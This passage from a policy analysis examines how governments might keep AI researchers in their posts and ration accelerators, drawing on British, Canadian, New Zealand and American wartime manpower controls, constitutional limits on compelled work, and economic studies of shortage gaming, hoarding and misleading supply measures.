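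Legal pressure can frighten specialists without making most of them leave. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie and colleagues, 2023) surveyed about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent after the China Initiative, a Justice Department campaign against economic espionage, and found that 61% had thought about leaving the country. But *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) followed 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at US institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still worked at US institutions six years later. The two groups differ, and the campaign involved prosecutions rather than licences. Still, the figures suggest that good jobs can keep most AI specialists in a country even when many of their peers feel unwelcome.

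## Keeping specialists in their posts and directing them to new work

A researcher barred from leaving the country can still resign or join a domestic competitor. To prevent that, a government can require permits to leave a job or hire someone. It can also order people into particular posts. Britain applied these controls to millions of civilians during the Second World War. Canada and New Zealand adopted similar ones, but the United States never gave officials a general power to tell civilians where to work.

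### Britain from 1939 to 1943

Britain entered the First World War with no controls to keep skilled men in their jobs. In 1914 the army's appeals for volunteers drew so many of them out of munitions factories that output fell behind the troops' needs. According to *Manpower*, an official history (Parker, 1957), the first remedy was to issue badges to indispensable workers. Employers chose who got one, and by mid-1915 the Admiralty alone had issued 400,000.

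In the next war the government moved in steps:

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Schedule of Reserved Occupations | Exempted men from military service by job and age |
| May 1940 | Defence Regulation 58A | Let the minister of labour direct anyone to any work they could do |
| June 1940 | Restriction on Engagement Order | Made engineering and building firms hire through state employment exchanges |
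| March 1941 | Essential Work Order | Required permission to leave or dismiss |
| March 1941 | Registration for Employment Order | Made women, and men above military age, register by age group |
| December 1941 | National Service Act | Extended conscription to women in their twenties and to older men |
| January 1942 | Control of Engagement Order | Extended control of hiring to young women |
| August 1943 | Notice of Termination Order | Made employers report departures that the Essential Work Order did not cover |

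Each of the early measures left a gap. The 1939 schedule kept skilled men out of the army even if they were idle, as Hancock and Gowing point out in the *Manpower* chapter of their official history of the British war economy. The hiring order of June 1940 stopped employers from poaching engineers through advertisements, but engineers could still resign, and workers could still leave bombed cities such as London and Coventry.

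The government at first relied on appeals to move people between jobs. In the summer of 1940, local panels interviewed 151,700 men who had been out of work for a month or more. About 64,000 were willing to take a job in another area. Another 50,000 refused for reasons the panels accepted, such as age, illness or a family that needed them, and fewer than 6,000 refused without a good reason. Compulsion would have added few workers from this group unless officials had been willing to override the accepted reasons too.

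By the end of that year, a committee under William Beveridge had concluded that the armed forces would need about 1.75 million more men by December 1941. Some of the worst shortages were of specialists. The country had at most 90,000 toolmakers and machine-setters and needed at least 130,000, and their work could not easily be broken down into simpler jobs. Two ordnance factories together had 18 skilled workers and urgently needed 48, without whom they could not train the unskilled people they hoped to employ.

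The last order in the table achieved little. Reports of departures overwhelmed the local offices with paperwork, and the ministry cancelled the order as soon as the war in Europe ended.

### What workers got in return

The Essential Work Order bound employers as well as workers, which made it more acceptable than the hated "leaving certificates" of the previous war. It worked as follows:

1. The ministry placed a firm on a register if its work was essential and its pay, conditions and welfare arrangements were adequate. It could register a firm provisionally while it checked.
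2. A worker who wanted to leave had to ask a National Service officer, an official of the ministry, who was supposed to answer within seven days. An employer needed the same permission to dismiss anyone, except for serious misconduct.
3. Either side could ask for a hearing before a local appeal board, which had one member from the employers, one from the workers and a chairman chosen by the minister.
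4. The employer had to pay a guaranteed wage even when there was temporarily no work.

Dockers gained the most from this exchange. They had always been casual labourers, unpaid on days without work. Under their version of the order they had to report for work eleven times a week and move to another port if told to, and in return they were paid for turning up even if nobody hired them.

Parker counts about 30,000 workplaces and 5 million workers under the various Essential Work Orders by the end of 1941. Hancock and Gowing give 29,000 workplaces and nearly 6 million workers. By either count, the requirement to stay in a job affected far more people than the power to direct workers to new ones.

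### The number of directions

Parker's figures for orders to take a job, added up by year, are:

| Period | Men, to building work | Men, to other work | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To December 1941 | 3,123 | 10,108 | 1,178 | 14,409 |
| 1942 | 196,467 | 33,150 | 11,993 | 241,610 |
| 1943 | 284,046 | 55,052 | 30,173 | 369,271 |
| 1944 | 238,260 | 102,693 | 31,715 | 372,668 |
| January–June 1945 | 40,145 | 36,041 | 12,554 | 88,740 |
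| Total | 762,041 | 237,044 | 87,613 | 1,086,698 |

Seventy per cent of the directions went to men in building and civil engineering, where the government often had to move crews to remote airfields and camps. The table counts orders, so a builder who moved from site to site may appear several times. It leaves out women directed under the National Service Acts and the young men the government chose by ballot for the coal mines.

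In the first 14 months after Bevin received his powers, officials issued only 2,943 directions. Parker thinks the power mattered mainly as indirect pressure. Most people accepted the job they were offered, often because they knew an official could order them to take it.

### Why Bevin waited

From late 1940, critics in Parliament and the press complained that Ernest Bevin, the minister of labour and a former trade union leader, was too timid. Hancock and Gowing mostly defend him. They argue that until well into 1941, war factories were short of machine tools, light alloys and skilled staff, and could not have used large numbers of unskilled people. The ministry also did not know whom to move. It had a register of engineers, but otherwise could not distinguish workers who should stay in their jobs, such as railway signalmen, from those who should change them, such as piano makers. Its local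 offices had spent the 1930s dealing with the unemployed and needed new staff and new ways of working.

Bevin also worried about consent. He told critics that he understood "the working classes of this country", many of whom remembered years of unemployment and distrusted both employers and officials. He refused to direct people into jobs with very low pay or bad conditions, so the government first had to improve canteens, transport and lodgings. The ministry was even more careful with women. By late August 1941 it had registered 1.56 million women and interviewed about 428,000 of them, but only 61,400 had gone into war industry or the women's services.

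The evidence on demand supports the official historians, though they had some reason to be kind to the government. There were few unfilled jobs for unskilled workers before the spring of 1941. The historians also concede that skilled men moved too slowly, partly because employers and supply ministries refused to release them, and that women directed into work could have filled some vacancies that summer.

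Most of the movement into war work needed no order. Many workers, perhaps most, moved into it because their factory switched from civilian to military production when it received a government contract. A government could also redirect AI researchers without changing their jobs, by giving their employer a contract, though the researchers might object. When Google worked on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, thousands of employees signed a protest, about a dozen resigned, and in 2018 the company decided not to renew the contract.

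### Permits in Canada and New Zealand

Canada relied more on controlling hiring. According to *Canada at War*, a handbook from the government's Wartime Information Board, from 1942 nobody could look for work or interview a worker without a permit from an employment office. Officials could limit a permit to one district, occupation or named employer. From 1943, a worker in a high-priority business also needed written permission to quit. The Wartime Bureau of Technical Personnel had to approve any employment of scientists and engineers.

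The handbook credits the 1943 rule with a "marked reduction" in labour turnover. Employment offices handled about 1.9 million placements that year, whereas Canada's compulsory transfer orders had moved only 18,880 people by May 1945, about one in six of the 108,327 men officials had called in. The army had already taken many of the fittest, others had family responsibilities, and some jobs that had looked unimportant turned out to matter to the community.

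New Zealand made every civilian liable to direction, whatever their age or sex. From January 1942 it also declared particular industries essential, beginning with dairy factories, power supply, hospitals and mines, and by March 1944 these declarations covered about 255,000 workers, or 40% of the labour force. Neither side could end a job in an essential business without the consent of a district manpower officer. Between 1942 and 1946 the officers decided more than 300,000 applications:

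| Applicant | Applications | Refused | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | 93,033 | 2,676 | 2.9% |
| Workers | 211,185 | 30,733 | 14.6% |

Officers refused workers' applications to leave five times as often as employers' applications to dismiss them. Dismissals usually released labour, while departures often took it away from essential jobs, so the difference doesn't prove bias. The refusal rates also understate how much the system restrained people, because those who expected a refusal had little reason to apply. The government noticed this effect in its separate control of hiring in towns, where it approved most applications because employers had learned to make only strong ones.

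### Why the United States did without

The United States had more spare labor than Britain. Gropman, in *Industrial Mobilization*, notes that 5 million Americans were still unemployed at the end of 1941, when Britain was already conscripting women. Hancock and Gowing estimate that about 49% of Britain's workforce was doing government work by July 1941. In the United States, the armed forces and civilian war jobs together still took no more than 40% of the workforce in mid-1944. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is large.

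Unions objected that a national service law would force people to work for private profit, and employers did not want officials choosing their staff. Roosevelt asked Congress for such a law in January 1944 and again a year later. The House passed a weaker bill, but the Senate rejected the final version in April 1945, when Germany was close to surrender.

The government used indirect pressure instead. Paul McNutt, who chaired the War Manpower Commission, began with what Time magazine called "nothing but advisory powers". In December 1942 Roosevelt gave him control of the 6,400 local draft boards, so he could tell them which men to take and which to leave in their jobs. In many areas, local plans discouraged employers from hiring anyone who had left essential work without a release. The commission imposed a minimum 48-hour week where labour was short, and the government placed some contracts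 in areas with more spare workers.

The draft was a strong threat to a fit man of 25 but not to a man of 50 or to any woman. It would be weaker still against AI researchers today, because American men must register for a possible draft only from age 18 to 25, and foreigners on temporary work visas are exempt.

### Permits for AI laboratories

A permit system would be easier to run for frontier AI than it was for wartime industry, since a few companies employ most of the people it would cover. Officials could register the leading laboratories and require official consent before anyone leaves them. That would stop a rival from hiring away a research team with offers of $100 million. A Canadian-style permit limited to one employer would also let the government choose where a researcher went next.

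Requiring specialists to get permission to leave would also stop useful departures. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company, and an official who wanted to protect OpenAI's work in 2020 might well have refused to let them go. A manpower officer in 1942 had the easier task of comparing a munitions plant with a shop. An official today would have to judge whether one researcher's idea was worth more at a start-up than at a large laboratory, and would probably favour the laboratory because its value was easier to see.

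The British exchange would be hard to reproduce too. A guaranteed wage, which meant a great deal to dockers, would matter little to researchers paid mainly in shares of a growing company. The government might have to compensate them for the shares or bonuses they would have received if it had let them change jobs.

### Legal limits on compelled work

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime. The Supreme Court has allowed the military draft, and in 1916 it upheld a Florida law that required men to work on the roads for a few days a year. But in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) it struck down a law that in practice let the state punish workers for quitting after they had taken an advance on their wages. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), during the Second World War, the court described the right to change employers as a worker's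 defence against oppressive conditions.

An order that kept a researcher at a private laboratory under threat of prison would face a serious constitutional challenge. The DPA does not authorize such an order, because its priority power excludes employment contracts. A rule that stopped other laboratories from hiring the researcher would be easier to defend, since the researcher could still quit.

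Conscription into the armed forces has the firmest legal basis. The power to draft anyone expired in 1973, so Congress would have to restore it. Congress has allowed people to be drafted for their skills before, when it authorized a special draft of doctors in 1950. Drafted researchers could work in a military laboratory, but assigning them to a private company would bring back the objection that they were being forced to work for someone else's profit.

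European law gives governments somewhat more room to compel work. Article 4 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits forced labour, but it exempts military service, normal civic duties and work required in an emergency that threatens the community's life or well-being. In 1963 the European Commission of Human Rights rejected a complaint from Iversen, a Norwegian dentist whom the state had ordered to practise in the far north for a year. Several members of the majority relied on the fact that the posting was short and well paid, and others on the local shortage of dentists. But the Commission was closely divided, and the patients had nobody else to treat them, so a government that only wanted to build a better model than its rivals would have a much weaker argument.

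The International Labour Organization's 1930 convention defines forced labour as involuntary work under threat of a penalty, but exempts work required in emergencies such as war. Britain's wartime controls would fit that exemption better than a permanent scheme for AI specialists would.

### Executives who volunteer for military service

Governments can also ask specialists to volunteer. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, who had led research at OpenAI. Their unit, Detachment 201, was meant to advise the Army on new technology. They did not have to complete ordinary basic training or give up their civilian careers.

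The expected commitment was about 120 hours a year, or 6% of a 2,000-hour working year. The Army could get useful advice in that time, but not a research programme. The arrangement also created conflicts of interest, because some of the officers' companies sell to the military. The Army said it would keep the officers away from decisions that could benefit their employers. This restriction protects the public but makes the officers less useful on the subjects they know best.

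Joining was voluntary, but in a national emergency the president can order reservists to active duty for up to two years. If many more specialists accepted commissions in peacetime, the government would have a small group it could call up without a new draft law, though some might decline a commission for that reason.

### Pressure on Nvidia over its chief executive

A government that cannot direct a person can pressure their employer. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026. The board said within days that it did not plan to bring him back, but on 23 November it voted unanimously to reinstate him.

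Three days later *The Washington Post* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, had discussed using the DPA to press the board to restore Huang. The officials reportedly considered his leadership vital to national security. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, an official explained that the government could have made Nvidia shift production to less profitable military projects.

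A Pentagon official denied the story, saying the conversations "never happened" and that neither Hegseth nor Feinberg had made such a proposal, according to Hindustan Times' *Pentagon denies Hegseth, other officials weighed using Cold War-era law to restore*. The original account relies on unnamed sources, and it was unclear whether the idea reached Trump or Vice President JD Vance. A person familiar with the board's thinking said the board had not regarded the talks as a threat, The Free Press Journal's *Pete Hegseth, Pentagon Officials Discussed Using Wartime Law To Pressure Nvidia Board* reported.

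The Act gives the president no clear power to appoint or restore a company's chief executive. Bill Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, also doubted that the Act would support tying up Nvidia in government contracts, and thought export controls would be more effective. His point about export controls is persuasive, because the government already decides which of Nvidia's chips may go to China. A rated order would have to serve national defence. If officials had placed one to change a board's vote, Nvidia could have argued that the defence purpose was a pretext. Judges usually defer to the president on what defence requires, so Nvidia might still have lost.

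The administration's open lobbying is better documented. Trump confirmed calling into a board meeting to urge Huang's return, according to Tom's Hardware's *US defense officials considered using Cold War law to force Nvidia*. Vance assured directors that the administration did not consider Huang a security risk. Nvidia acknowledged receiving input from senior levels of the government. Because the board was already under this much pressure, nobody can tell what difference a DPA threat would have made, even if officials had discussed one.

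### Attendance and creative effort

Under the wartime Essential Work Order, an employer could report a worker who was persistently late or absent, and a National Service officer could then order that worker to be present at set hours. Enforcing attendance did much to secure output on a production line, because the machines set much of the pace and a foreman could count the shells produced.

Attendance guarantees much less in a laboratory, because a specialist's most valuable contribution may be a suggestion that nobody asked for, and nobody would notice if the specialist never made it.

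Compulsion has produced creative work. Andrei Tupolev designed the Soviet Tu-2 bomber while he was a prisoner in a secret police design bureau. He worked under threat of a labour camp, which no democratic government could use. Test flights also soon showed whether a design was any good. The Soviet Union had less success with the German rocket engineers it deported in 1946. It distrusted them, kept them apart from its main missile programme and sent them home in the 1950s. A government that forced unwilling researchers to stay in a frontier laboratory would face the same choice between trusting them with its secrets and wasting much of their ability.

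Even without sabotage, an order to stay can reduce output by causing resentment among people who never meant to leave. Suppose a laboratory has 100 equally good researchers and 20 want to leave. If an order keeps those 20 working at half their normal effort, the laboratory gains the equivalent of 10 researchers. It loses that gain if the other 80 reduce their effort by 12.5%. If 50 wanted to leave, the order would gain the equivalent of 25 researchers, and the other 50 would have to halve their effort to cancel that gain. But the government would then depend on a laboratory where half the staff were working against their will.

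## Why controls can misstate the shortage

Before a government allocates chips or ties researchers to their posts, it has to estimate the shortage. Buyers who expect rationing may ask for more than they need, which makes the shortage look larger than it is. Officials also often count what is easy to see instead of what they need to know, which can make the estimate too high or too low.

### Why buyers ask for more than they need

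Shortage gaming means asking for more than one needs because one expects to receive only part of the request. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, modelled it with a manufacturer that sells to several identical shops. The shops must order before anyone knows how much the manufacturer will produce. If orders exceed output, the manufacturer divides the output in proportion to the orders. Each shop weighs the cost of running out against the cost of unsold stock. They proved that each shop orders more than it would if supply were unlimited. The shops are perfectly rational, so the result does not depend on panic or bad judgement.

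If total requests *R* exceed the supply *S*, a buyer that requests *r* units under this rule receives

*a* = *S* × *r* / *R*.

Suppose a government has 100,000 accelerators to allocate, and buyers A, B and C need 50,000, 40,000 and 30,000. The true shortage is 20,000, but the reported one depends on how the buyers behave:

| What the buyers do | Total requests | Reported shortage | A receives | B receives | C receives |
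|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All state their needs | 120,000 | 20,000 | 41,667 | 33,333 | 25,000 |
| A doubles its request | 170,000 | 70,000 | 58,824 | 23,529 | 17,647 |
| All double their requests | 240,000 | 140,000 | 41,667 | 33,333 | 25,000 |

When only A doubles its request, it gains about 17,000 accelerators at the expense of B and C, including 8,824 that it can't use. B and C are then 28,824 short between them, so the false claim worsens the real shortage. If everyone doubles their request, nobody gains, but officials see a shortage seven times the true one.

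If B and C are honest, A can request 70,000 and receive exactly the 50,000 it needs, so a careful buyer would not double its request. B's best response is to request about 67,000, and A's best response to that is about 97,000. The requests keep rising because 100,000 accelerators cannot satisfy all three buyers. *An Equilibrium Analysis of Linear, Proportional and Uniform Allocation of Scarce Capacity* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) shows that proportional rationing may have no equilibrium, meaning no set of requests that every buyer would be content to leave unchanged. In that case, a buyer can justify requesting any amount above its need.

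Real buyers are less extreme. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* examined 1,370 days of records from a supplier and the 73 stores it served. When the supplier ran low, the stores rushed to build up their stocks. The study measured how much more shipments fluctuated than sales, and these rushes raised its measures by 6% to 19%, which is significant but far from a doubling of orders.

### Dividing the supply equally

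Officials can remove the incentive to exaggerate by dividing supply equally and capping each buyer's share at its request. In the example, an equal share is 33,333 accelerators. C asked for only 30,000, so it receives all of them, and A and B split the remaining 70,000 and get 35,000 each. If A doubles its request, it still gets 35,000. C could get 33,333 by exaggerating, but it has no use for the extra chips. No buyer benefits from misstating its need, so the reported shortage is the true one. Lariviere and Cachon showed that honest requests are the only equilibrium under this rule.

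The result assumes that buyers care only about their own supply. If C competes with A and B, it might take 3,333 chips it does not need so that each rival gets 1,667 fewer. *Capacity Allocation Under Retail Competition* (Cho and Tang, 2014) cites a finding that equal division does not prevent gaming when two retailers compete for the same market. The objection applies to frontier AI developers because they compete fiercely.

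A buyer could also pretend to be two buyers. If A applied through two subsidiaries that each asked for 25,000 accelerators, there would be four applicants, each entitled to 25,000. A would receive its full 50,000, and B and C would get 25,000 each. Officials would have to know who ultimately owns each applicant to divide the accelerators equally among buyers.

Even if equal division worked perfectly, it would give A only 70% of what it needs and C everything it needs, whatever their projects were worth. *Capacity Choice and Allocation*, by the same two researchers, shows that this trade-off is general, because no rule that makes buyers reveal their true needs can also maximise their total profits. A rule that encourages buyers to exaggerate may also lead the supplier to build more capacity, which sometimes benefits everyone. A government that wants more chip plants might therefore tolerate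 some inflated orders, but new plants would not open in time to help it divide this month's supply.

### Hoarding in planned economies and wartime plants

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described hoarding across a whole economy in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). A factory manager under central planning could not rely on deliveries, so he ordered early, asked for too much and kept whatever arrived. This made materials scarcer for other factories and gave their managers more reason to hoard. Kornai blamed the *soft budget constraint*, his term for the state covering the losses of factories that overspent. Because of it, managers had little financial reason to avoid paying for materials that sat idle. Severe shortages therefore existed alongside large unused stocks.

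Many wartime companies had soft budgets too. Under a cost-plus contract, the government paid whatever a job cost and added a profit, so the company lost nothing by employing people it did not need. MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* includes a British report relaying complaints that such contracts accounted for the "freezing" of skilled workers. According to VQR, an American quarterly, Detroit factories retooling for war production kept idle labourers and skilled technicians on the payroll so that they would not leave for other jobs.

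There were signs of the same problem nationally. TIME's *Puget Sound Purge* reported that 63.5 million Americans were employed, more than planners had once thought necessary to meet every military and civilian production goal, yet the country was missing those goals. The magazine thought employers might be hoarding labour, planners might have set their estimates too low, or both, but it was impossible to tell which from the employment total.

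The best evidence comes from the American west coast, where aircraft plants and shipyards reported alarming shortages of workers in 1943. That autumn the War Manpower Commission set a ceiling on the number of people each plant could employ. *Allocating Labor Supply*, a chapter of an official history of the war administration, reports that some employers then drastically reduced their stated needs, and it describes the apparent tightness of the labour market as "partly a statistical illusion". The lower figures may also have been wrong, because the government could move contracts out of areas that were short of workers, and some employers may have understated their needs to keep their contracts.

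Colonel William Volandt, who worked on labour problems for the Army Air Forces, suspected his own service of exaggerating its demands. He compared this to an old Army story about a cavalry commander who always received half the horseshoes he ordered. The commander finally ordered far more than he needed, and the Army sent them all.

Private AI developers face harder budget constraints than Kornai's factories did, because a company that rents accelerators pays for idle ones too. But a developer with plenty of investors' money might pay for idle accelerators for a while to keep its place in the queue. A national AI project on a cost-plus contract would have even less reason to give up spare chips.

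### Duplicate orders for chips and electricity

A buyer can also inflate demand by placing the same order with several suppliers. Computer makers did this in the 1980s when they feared a shortage of memory chips, buying from whichever supplier delivered first and cancelling the other orders. During the 2021 chip shortage, TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, said that more chips were going into factories than coming out in finished products, and concluded that somebody was stockpiling them. The Commerce Department's survey found very low stocks at the median chip user, but distributors or a minority of companies could still have held large stockpiles.

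The exaggeration can grow as it moves up the supply chain. Suppose a developer needs 10,000 accelerators and asks two cloud companies for 10,000 each. If each cloud company adds 20% in case Nvidia cuts its order, Nvidia receives orders for 24,000. Lee and colleagues warned that order data in a shortage may have "little or even negative informational value". A government that measured the shortage from Nvidia's order book would have the same problem.

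The queue for electricity in Texas shows how large such totals can become. By 2026 large users had asked to connect about 474 gigawatts of demand to the state's main grid, more than five times the grid's August 2023 peak of 85.5 gigawatts. That was also roughly 20 times what all the accelerators in Epoch AI's worldwide count would draw, even after doubling the chips' own consumption to cover the rest of the data centre. The size of the queue led to an audit in 2026.

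Some of these projects were for later years, and not all were data centres, so the comparison does not prove that most of the requests were false. But a developer that wants one site can apply for several and build at whichever gets power first. If it files five requests for the same 1-gigawatt data centre, the queue grows by 5 gigawatts while real demand grows by 1. Grid companies that believed the total might build unneeded power lines that other customers would have to pay for, and those that dismissed it might build too few.

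### Licensed chips and working chips

Officials can also misjudge the supply. A licence for an accelerator does not mean that anyone is using it, and something can go wrong at every step in between. The figures for a hypothetical company might be:

| Stage | Accelerators | What keeps the rest from getting further |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed | 100,000 | The buyer delays, or its own government objects |
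| Shipped | 80,000 | Racks, cables or cooling equipment are missing |
| Installed | 60,000 | The site lacks transformers or a grid connection |
| Powered | 40,000 | Machines break down or wait between jobs |
| In use at a given moment | 28,000 | |

An official who counted licences would think the company had more than three times the computing power it was using. Even sales figures can overstate the computing power in use. About a fifth of what Epoch AI counted as sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

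American licences for China show an extreme gap between approvals and deliveries. None of the nearly 880,000 approved chips, 75,000 of them for Alibaba, had shipped by May 2026, so the approvals had added nothing to China's computing power. These figures were six months old when Representative Brian Mast, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released the records on 19 November. By then, Lau and colleagues report, Nvidia said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The number of licences is therefore a poor measure of what Chinese developers gained, though critics could still object to what the approvals permitted.

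Even a count of installed chips can hide a shortage of electricity. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that his problem was a lack of powered buildings, not chips, and that some chips were sitting in inventory because he could not plug them in. The hypothetical company has 20,000 accelerators in the same position. If the government responded to its complaints by sending another 10,000, the company would have 30,000 idle accelerators, when a transformer would have been more useful for powering the ones it already had.

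Controls that measure only computing power can also hide a shortage of memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, but an H100 usually has 80 gigabytes of memory and an H200 has 141. A model that needed 1,100 gigabytes would fit on eight H200s or 14 H100s. A register that recorded only TPP would show 75% more computing power for the 14 H100s, although either group could hold just one copy of the model. A country could therefore register plenty of computing power and still lack the memory to serve its users. Thresholds in FLOP have the same weakness because they measure only arithmetic.

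### Job titles and salaries

Officials may misjudge a shortage of people if they count job titles instead of skills. Suppose a register lists 1,000 machine-learning engineers and the country's laboratories have 900 posts, so there seem to be 100 people to spare. If 60 of those posts require experience of training models on tens of thousands of chips, and only 20 people have it, the laboratories are 40 specialists short. Officials can also overestimate a shortage if the register leaves out physicists or network engineers who could learn the work in a few months.

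A reported shortage of specialists may also reflect pay more than the number of people. In February 1942, Canada's Wartime Bureau of Technical Personnel estimated that industry's demand for professional engineers exceeded supply by about 1,000, according to the Nelson Evening Mail's *Canadian Manpower* (1942). The published figure did not include the salaries on offer. At higher salaries, some employers might have wanted fewer engineers, and some engineers in other work might have returned to the profession.

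American employers complained of a similar shortage of engineers in the 1950s. The economists David Blank and George Stigler examined several decades of engineers' pay and found little sign of a shortage, because that pay had fallen relative to other earnings. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron offered an explanation for the complaints in *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (1959), arguing that salaries rise too slowly to keep up when demand grows steadily. A company takes time to notice that it cannot fill its posts and to approve higher pay, and it may have to give its existing engineers a raise too. Meanwhile, it has vacancies at the salary it is offering.

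In a simple version of their model, vacancies push salaries up at a rate *k*, and the salary that would fill every post rises by *g* a year. The number of vacancies then settles at

*V* = *g* / *k*.

If the salary needed to fill every post rises by $20,000 a year, and every 100 vacancies raise actual salaries by $10,000 a year, then *k* is $100 per vacancy and the market will have 200 vacancies as long as demand keeps growing at that pace. If salaries responded twice as quickly, there would be 100. Arrow and Capron thought the model suited engineers and scientists, because military research had rapidly increased demand for them.

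Boeing's Seattle aircraft plant had this problem in 1943, partly because of the government's wage controls. Its starting pay was 67.5 cents an hour, while nearby shipyards offered 95. *Allocating Labor Supply* reports that the plant had employed 250,000 people since June 1940 but had only 39,000 workers in June 1943. It needed many of its recruits to replace people who had left. That September the National War Labor Board let Boeing raise starting pay to 82.5 cents. Production reached a record in November, although only about half of the promised recruits had arrived by early October. Boeing and the Army had also improved housing, transport and child care, so higher pay may not have been the only cause.

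Salaries that are slow to rise explain less of the shortage of top AI researchers. If Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million, pay was responding quickly, but higher pay cannot add experienced researchers within a year. Slow-rising salaries explain more of the US government's shortage, because federal pay rules limit most civil servants to about $200,000 a year. Some of the government's "talent deficit" is therefore probably a shortage of people willing to work for that salary. An order that stopped researchers from changing jobs would make this kind of shortage last longer, since employers raise pay partly because their staff can leave.

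### Shortages that disappear from the records

Controls can also make a real shortage look smaller. Suppose 100 laboratories apply for a licence for accelerators, and officials refuse 40 of them. The next year all 100 still want accelerators, but only 55 apply, because the 40 refused earlier and five others expect to fail. If officials refuse five of the 55, recorded unmet demand falls from 40 laboratories to five, while the number that want accelerators and cannot get them rises from 40 to 50.

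Economic statistics often leave out people who want something but aren't trying to get it. The main American unemployment rate excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking, so it can fall because people give up. Similarly, New Zealand's records of wartime applications to leave a job left out workers who wanted to leave but didn't apply.

Users may also adapt so well to limited compute that they no longer appear to need more. A university researcher who expects no access to a large cluster plans a small experiment and requests ten accelerators in her grant application instead of 1,000. Officials could ask a sample of laboratories, including those that never applied, what they would do with more compute. But laboratories would lose nothing by overstating their needs in a hypothetical answer, so this would invite the exaggeration that officials were trying to avoid.

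### Audits and records of use

The most direct way to deal with false claims is to check them. *Full Tide of War* credits independent reviewers at the War Production Board with large cuts in inflated military requests. They caught supply officers trying to finish equipment in 1942 that would have spent two years in storage. The reviewers also had to judge what industry could supply, and the board made mistakes in doing so. In January 1942 it estimated that industry could meet about $40 billion of the services' $60 billion programme for the year. Industry produced about 10% more than that, so the real gap was closer to $16 billion than to the estimated $20 billion.

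Audits depend on access. On the US west coast, the War Manpower Commission's labour experts could not enter the largest aircraft plants and shipyards, because managers and the military agencies that bought from them regarded staffing as their own business. Britain gave its inspectors more authority. In UK Parliament's *Shipyards Inspecting Officers*, the junior labour minister George Tomlinson rejected a request to suspend shipyard inspections, saying his department could not do its job without them. He pointed out that many inspectors had been managers, but conceded that some friction was inevitable.

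Audits also need a large enough penalty to deter false claims. If officials check one claim in ten and detect half of the false ones they check, a false claim has a 5% chance of being caught. The penalty would then have to be at least $200 million to deter a company that expects to gain $10 million from exaggerating. The DPA's maximum fine of $10,000 would not deter it, though the possible prison term might worry its executives. Checking more claims would allow smaller penalties, but the government would have to find more auditors who understand AI research, and many people who do already work for the companies that make the claims.

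Metering could replace some of this judgement with records. Cloud companies already measure how long each customer uses a machine, and officials could compare those records with the customer's request. But a busy chip may not be doing anything useful. One common measure of utilisation shows only whether a chip is running some program, so a chip that is waiting for data from other chips can appear fully used. A developer could also repeat old experiments to protect its allocation. Detailed records of what each program does would be harder to fake, but they could reveal trade secrets.

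Officials could base future allocations on past use instead of requests. Lee and colleagues report that General Motors, Texas Instruments and Hewlett-Packard divided scarce products according to past sales. Buyers then gain nothing from a large order, but *Capacity Allocation Using Past Sales* (Lariviere and Cachon, 1999) found that retailers under this system push up their sales when demand is low to secure more supply later. Developers could likewise push up their compute use, and they would not need customers to do so. A new laboratory would also have no record and therefore get no allocation, however good its ideas were.

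### Deposits and binding orders

A deposit penalizes inflated requests but may not prevent them. Suppose accelerators cost $30,000 each, and a buyer loses a 10% deposit on each one it is allotted but does not take. In the first example, A doubled its request and was allotted 8,824 more accelerators than it needed, so it would lose about $26.5 million by declining them. But it also got 8,333 accelerators that it needed and would not have received with an honest request. It would have paid about $3,200 extra for each of these, which a developer in a hurry might consider cheap.

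If A had asked for 70,000, it would have received what it needed and lost nothing. The deposit works mainly because buyers cannot predict their rivals' requests so precisely. It is also hardest on small companies. C's honest request for 30,000 accelerators would require a deposit of $90 million, which the largest cloud companies could easily raise but a start-up might not be able to.

Texas enacted a mild version of this in 2025, before the queue reached 474 gigawatts. The law requires large electricity users to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study and to disclose similar requests elsewhere in Texas. The fee is trivial for a 1-gigawatt data centre that costs tens of billions of dollars. The disclosure rule should be more useful against duplicate requests, but it does not cover those the same company has made in other states.

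Limits on cancellation can be stricter than a deposit. Lee and colleagues describe a contract in which a buyer gives its first forecast 18 weeks before delivery. It can change that forecast by up to 30% four weeks later and by up to 15% four weeks after that, and then the order is binding. A buyer that needed 10,000 units but first forecast 20,000 could reduce its order to 14,000 and then to 11,900, so it would have to buy at least 1,900 units it did not need. Honest buyers also lose flexibility. If a laboratory abandons a training run because an early test fails, a binding order would leave it with chips it had expected to use.

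Buyers also exaggerate their needs when they fear a shortage that does not exist. Lee and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could prevent some of this by sharing their production and stock figures. This would cost little, but if the shortage is real, sharing accurate figures could start the rush that officials want to avoid.

### Resale and prices

If buyers can resell or sublet unused chips, they give up income by leaving them idle. SpaceX, for example, could rent out part of its capacity without an official first having to identify it as spare.

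But resale works badly when the government has set the original price too low. If A pays $30,000 for each accelerator and others will pay $45,000, A can sell its 8,824 surplus chips for a profit of about $132 million, which would give it a reason to ask for more next time. Officials could require companies to return surplus chips at the price they paid, but companies would then have little reason to admit to a surplus. A resale market would also need the same customer checks as the original sale, or chips could reach buyers that export licences are meant to exclude.

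Prices can show how badly buyers want something, because buyers have to pay for what they get. If the 100,000 accelerators were auctioned, A could still bid for all of them, but it would have to pay for every one it won. A rise in the rental price of H100s would also be more informative than a rise in requests for them, at least if many independent suppliers and customers were trading.

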